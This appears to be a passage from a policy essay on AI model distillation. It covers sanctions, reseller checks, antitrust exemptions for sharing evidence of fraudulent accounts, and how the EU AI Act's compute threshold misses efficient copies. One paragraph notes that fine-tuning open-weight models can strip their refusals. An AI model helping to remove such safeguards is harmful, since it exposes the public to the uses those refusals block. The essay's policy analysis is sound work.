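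The bill applies to foreign entities of concern, so it would not directly punish an American academic who distils Claude, but its indirect effects could be large. Just Security explains that if the president froze a Chinese developer's assets, American firms that have built products on that developer's open-weight models might not know whether they could keep using them. Cloud companies would have to screen customers for links to listed firms. Nathan Lambert expects such burdens to fall more heavily on American academics and small companies than on the Chinese developers. Just Security, which supports sanctions, accepts that the problem is real and proposes general licences and transition periods to limit it. A general licence for weights already downloaded would address much of Lambert's concern without reducing safety, because sanctions can't recall those weights anyway.

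Sokhansanj objects more broadly that treating distillation as theft would give AI companies a new property right in their models' outputs. Those companies learned from other people's writing, open-source software and published research, and a right to stop others from learning from them would concentrate the industry further. IAPS replies that the possible harm justifies precaution, however effective distillation turns out to be. Precaution is a good reason to take steps that are easy to carry out and reverse, such as sharing evidence about fraudulent accounts, but a much weaker reason to create a new property right, which would be hard to take back if distillation proved less important than feared.

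### Resellers and shared evidence

IAPS points out that resellers earn more by selling more access, which gives them an incentive not to ask what customers want it for. It proposes that NIST write a framework of minimum defences for smaller model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, covering access controls, monitoring and response. The framework would mainly help honest firms that lack expertise. A reseller whose business is hiding its customers would ignore it unless a law made it compulsory, and many such resellers operate outside the United States. Just Security therefore recommends that American diplomats seek help from the countries where these resellers are based.

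Identity checks on resellers' customers could also make other kinds of misuse harder. Britain's cyber security agency has reported that criminals use illegal resellers to reach commercial models. Requiring these checks would affect those criminals as well as those copying models, and Toner recommends looking for this kind of broad benefit.

Nearly every side supports sharing evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already exchange some information, but Toner says their lawyers advise limiting it, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission addressed the same worry about cybersecurity by declaring that competition law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing, and Congress wrote that position into law the following year. The Law Reform Institute, where Just Security's author works, has asked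 the two agencies for a similar statement on distillation. Sokhansanj also supports a narrow exemption. The 2015 law was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it, so a separate statement would give the companies more legal certainty.

An antitrust exemption should cover technical signs of abuse, such as the payment details used by a fraudulent network, but not prices or decisions about which rivals to serve. Otherwise, leading developers could use the fight against copying to agree on which rivals to shut out of the market.

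### Rules on the released model

The European Union's AI Act contains little about how developers obtain training data from other models. It sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, with heavier ones for those whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. These developers must test their models, including by simulated attack, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the ordinary duties unless they pose systemic risk. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines since August 2026.

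A Chinese company that offers a highly capable copied model in Europe has the same duties as the owner of the original. It can't excuse missing safeguards by saying its model was cheap to build. Regulators don't have to prove where the abilities came from, so they avoid the hardest question in the American approach, which is who copied whom.

The Act does have a weakness where copies are concerned. It presumes systemic risk when the computing used in training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, and copying lets a developer reach a given level of ability with less. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on about 18 trillion tokens, so for the 32-billion-parameter version the estimate is

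6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.8 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴

which is about a third of the threshold. DeepSeek's 32B copy of R1 started from that model. The Act's preamble also counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data, but for 800,000 samples this would add less than a thousandth. So a copy that far outscored GPT-4o at competition mathematics would have stayed under the line. By the same estimate R1 itself would too, which suggests that the threshold misses efficient models generally. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including its benchmark results and number of users, and for copies that power may matter more than the presumption.

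Rules on released models are also less effective for models with open weights, because a published model can pass every test and still lose its refusals when someone fine-tunes it. A regulator could require safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Developers don't yet know how to provide them reliably, so for the most capable models the requirement would come close to a ban on publishing weights. That would hurt researchers and small companies more than any of the measures against distillation. A regulator could limit the harm by applying the requirement only to models that, without their refusals, would be clearly more dangerous than anything people can already download.

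The Act applies to companies outside Europe that offer their models there, but a developer can avoid it by staying out of the European market, and people elsewhere can still download its weights. The United States has no federal equivalent. Toner recommends starting by requiring leading American developers to disclose their test results and explain why they consider their precautions sufficient. That would show the government how much safety work the original models receive. The government would still have to run its own tests to learn the same about a copy from abroad, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.
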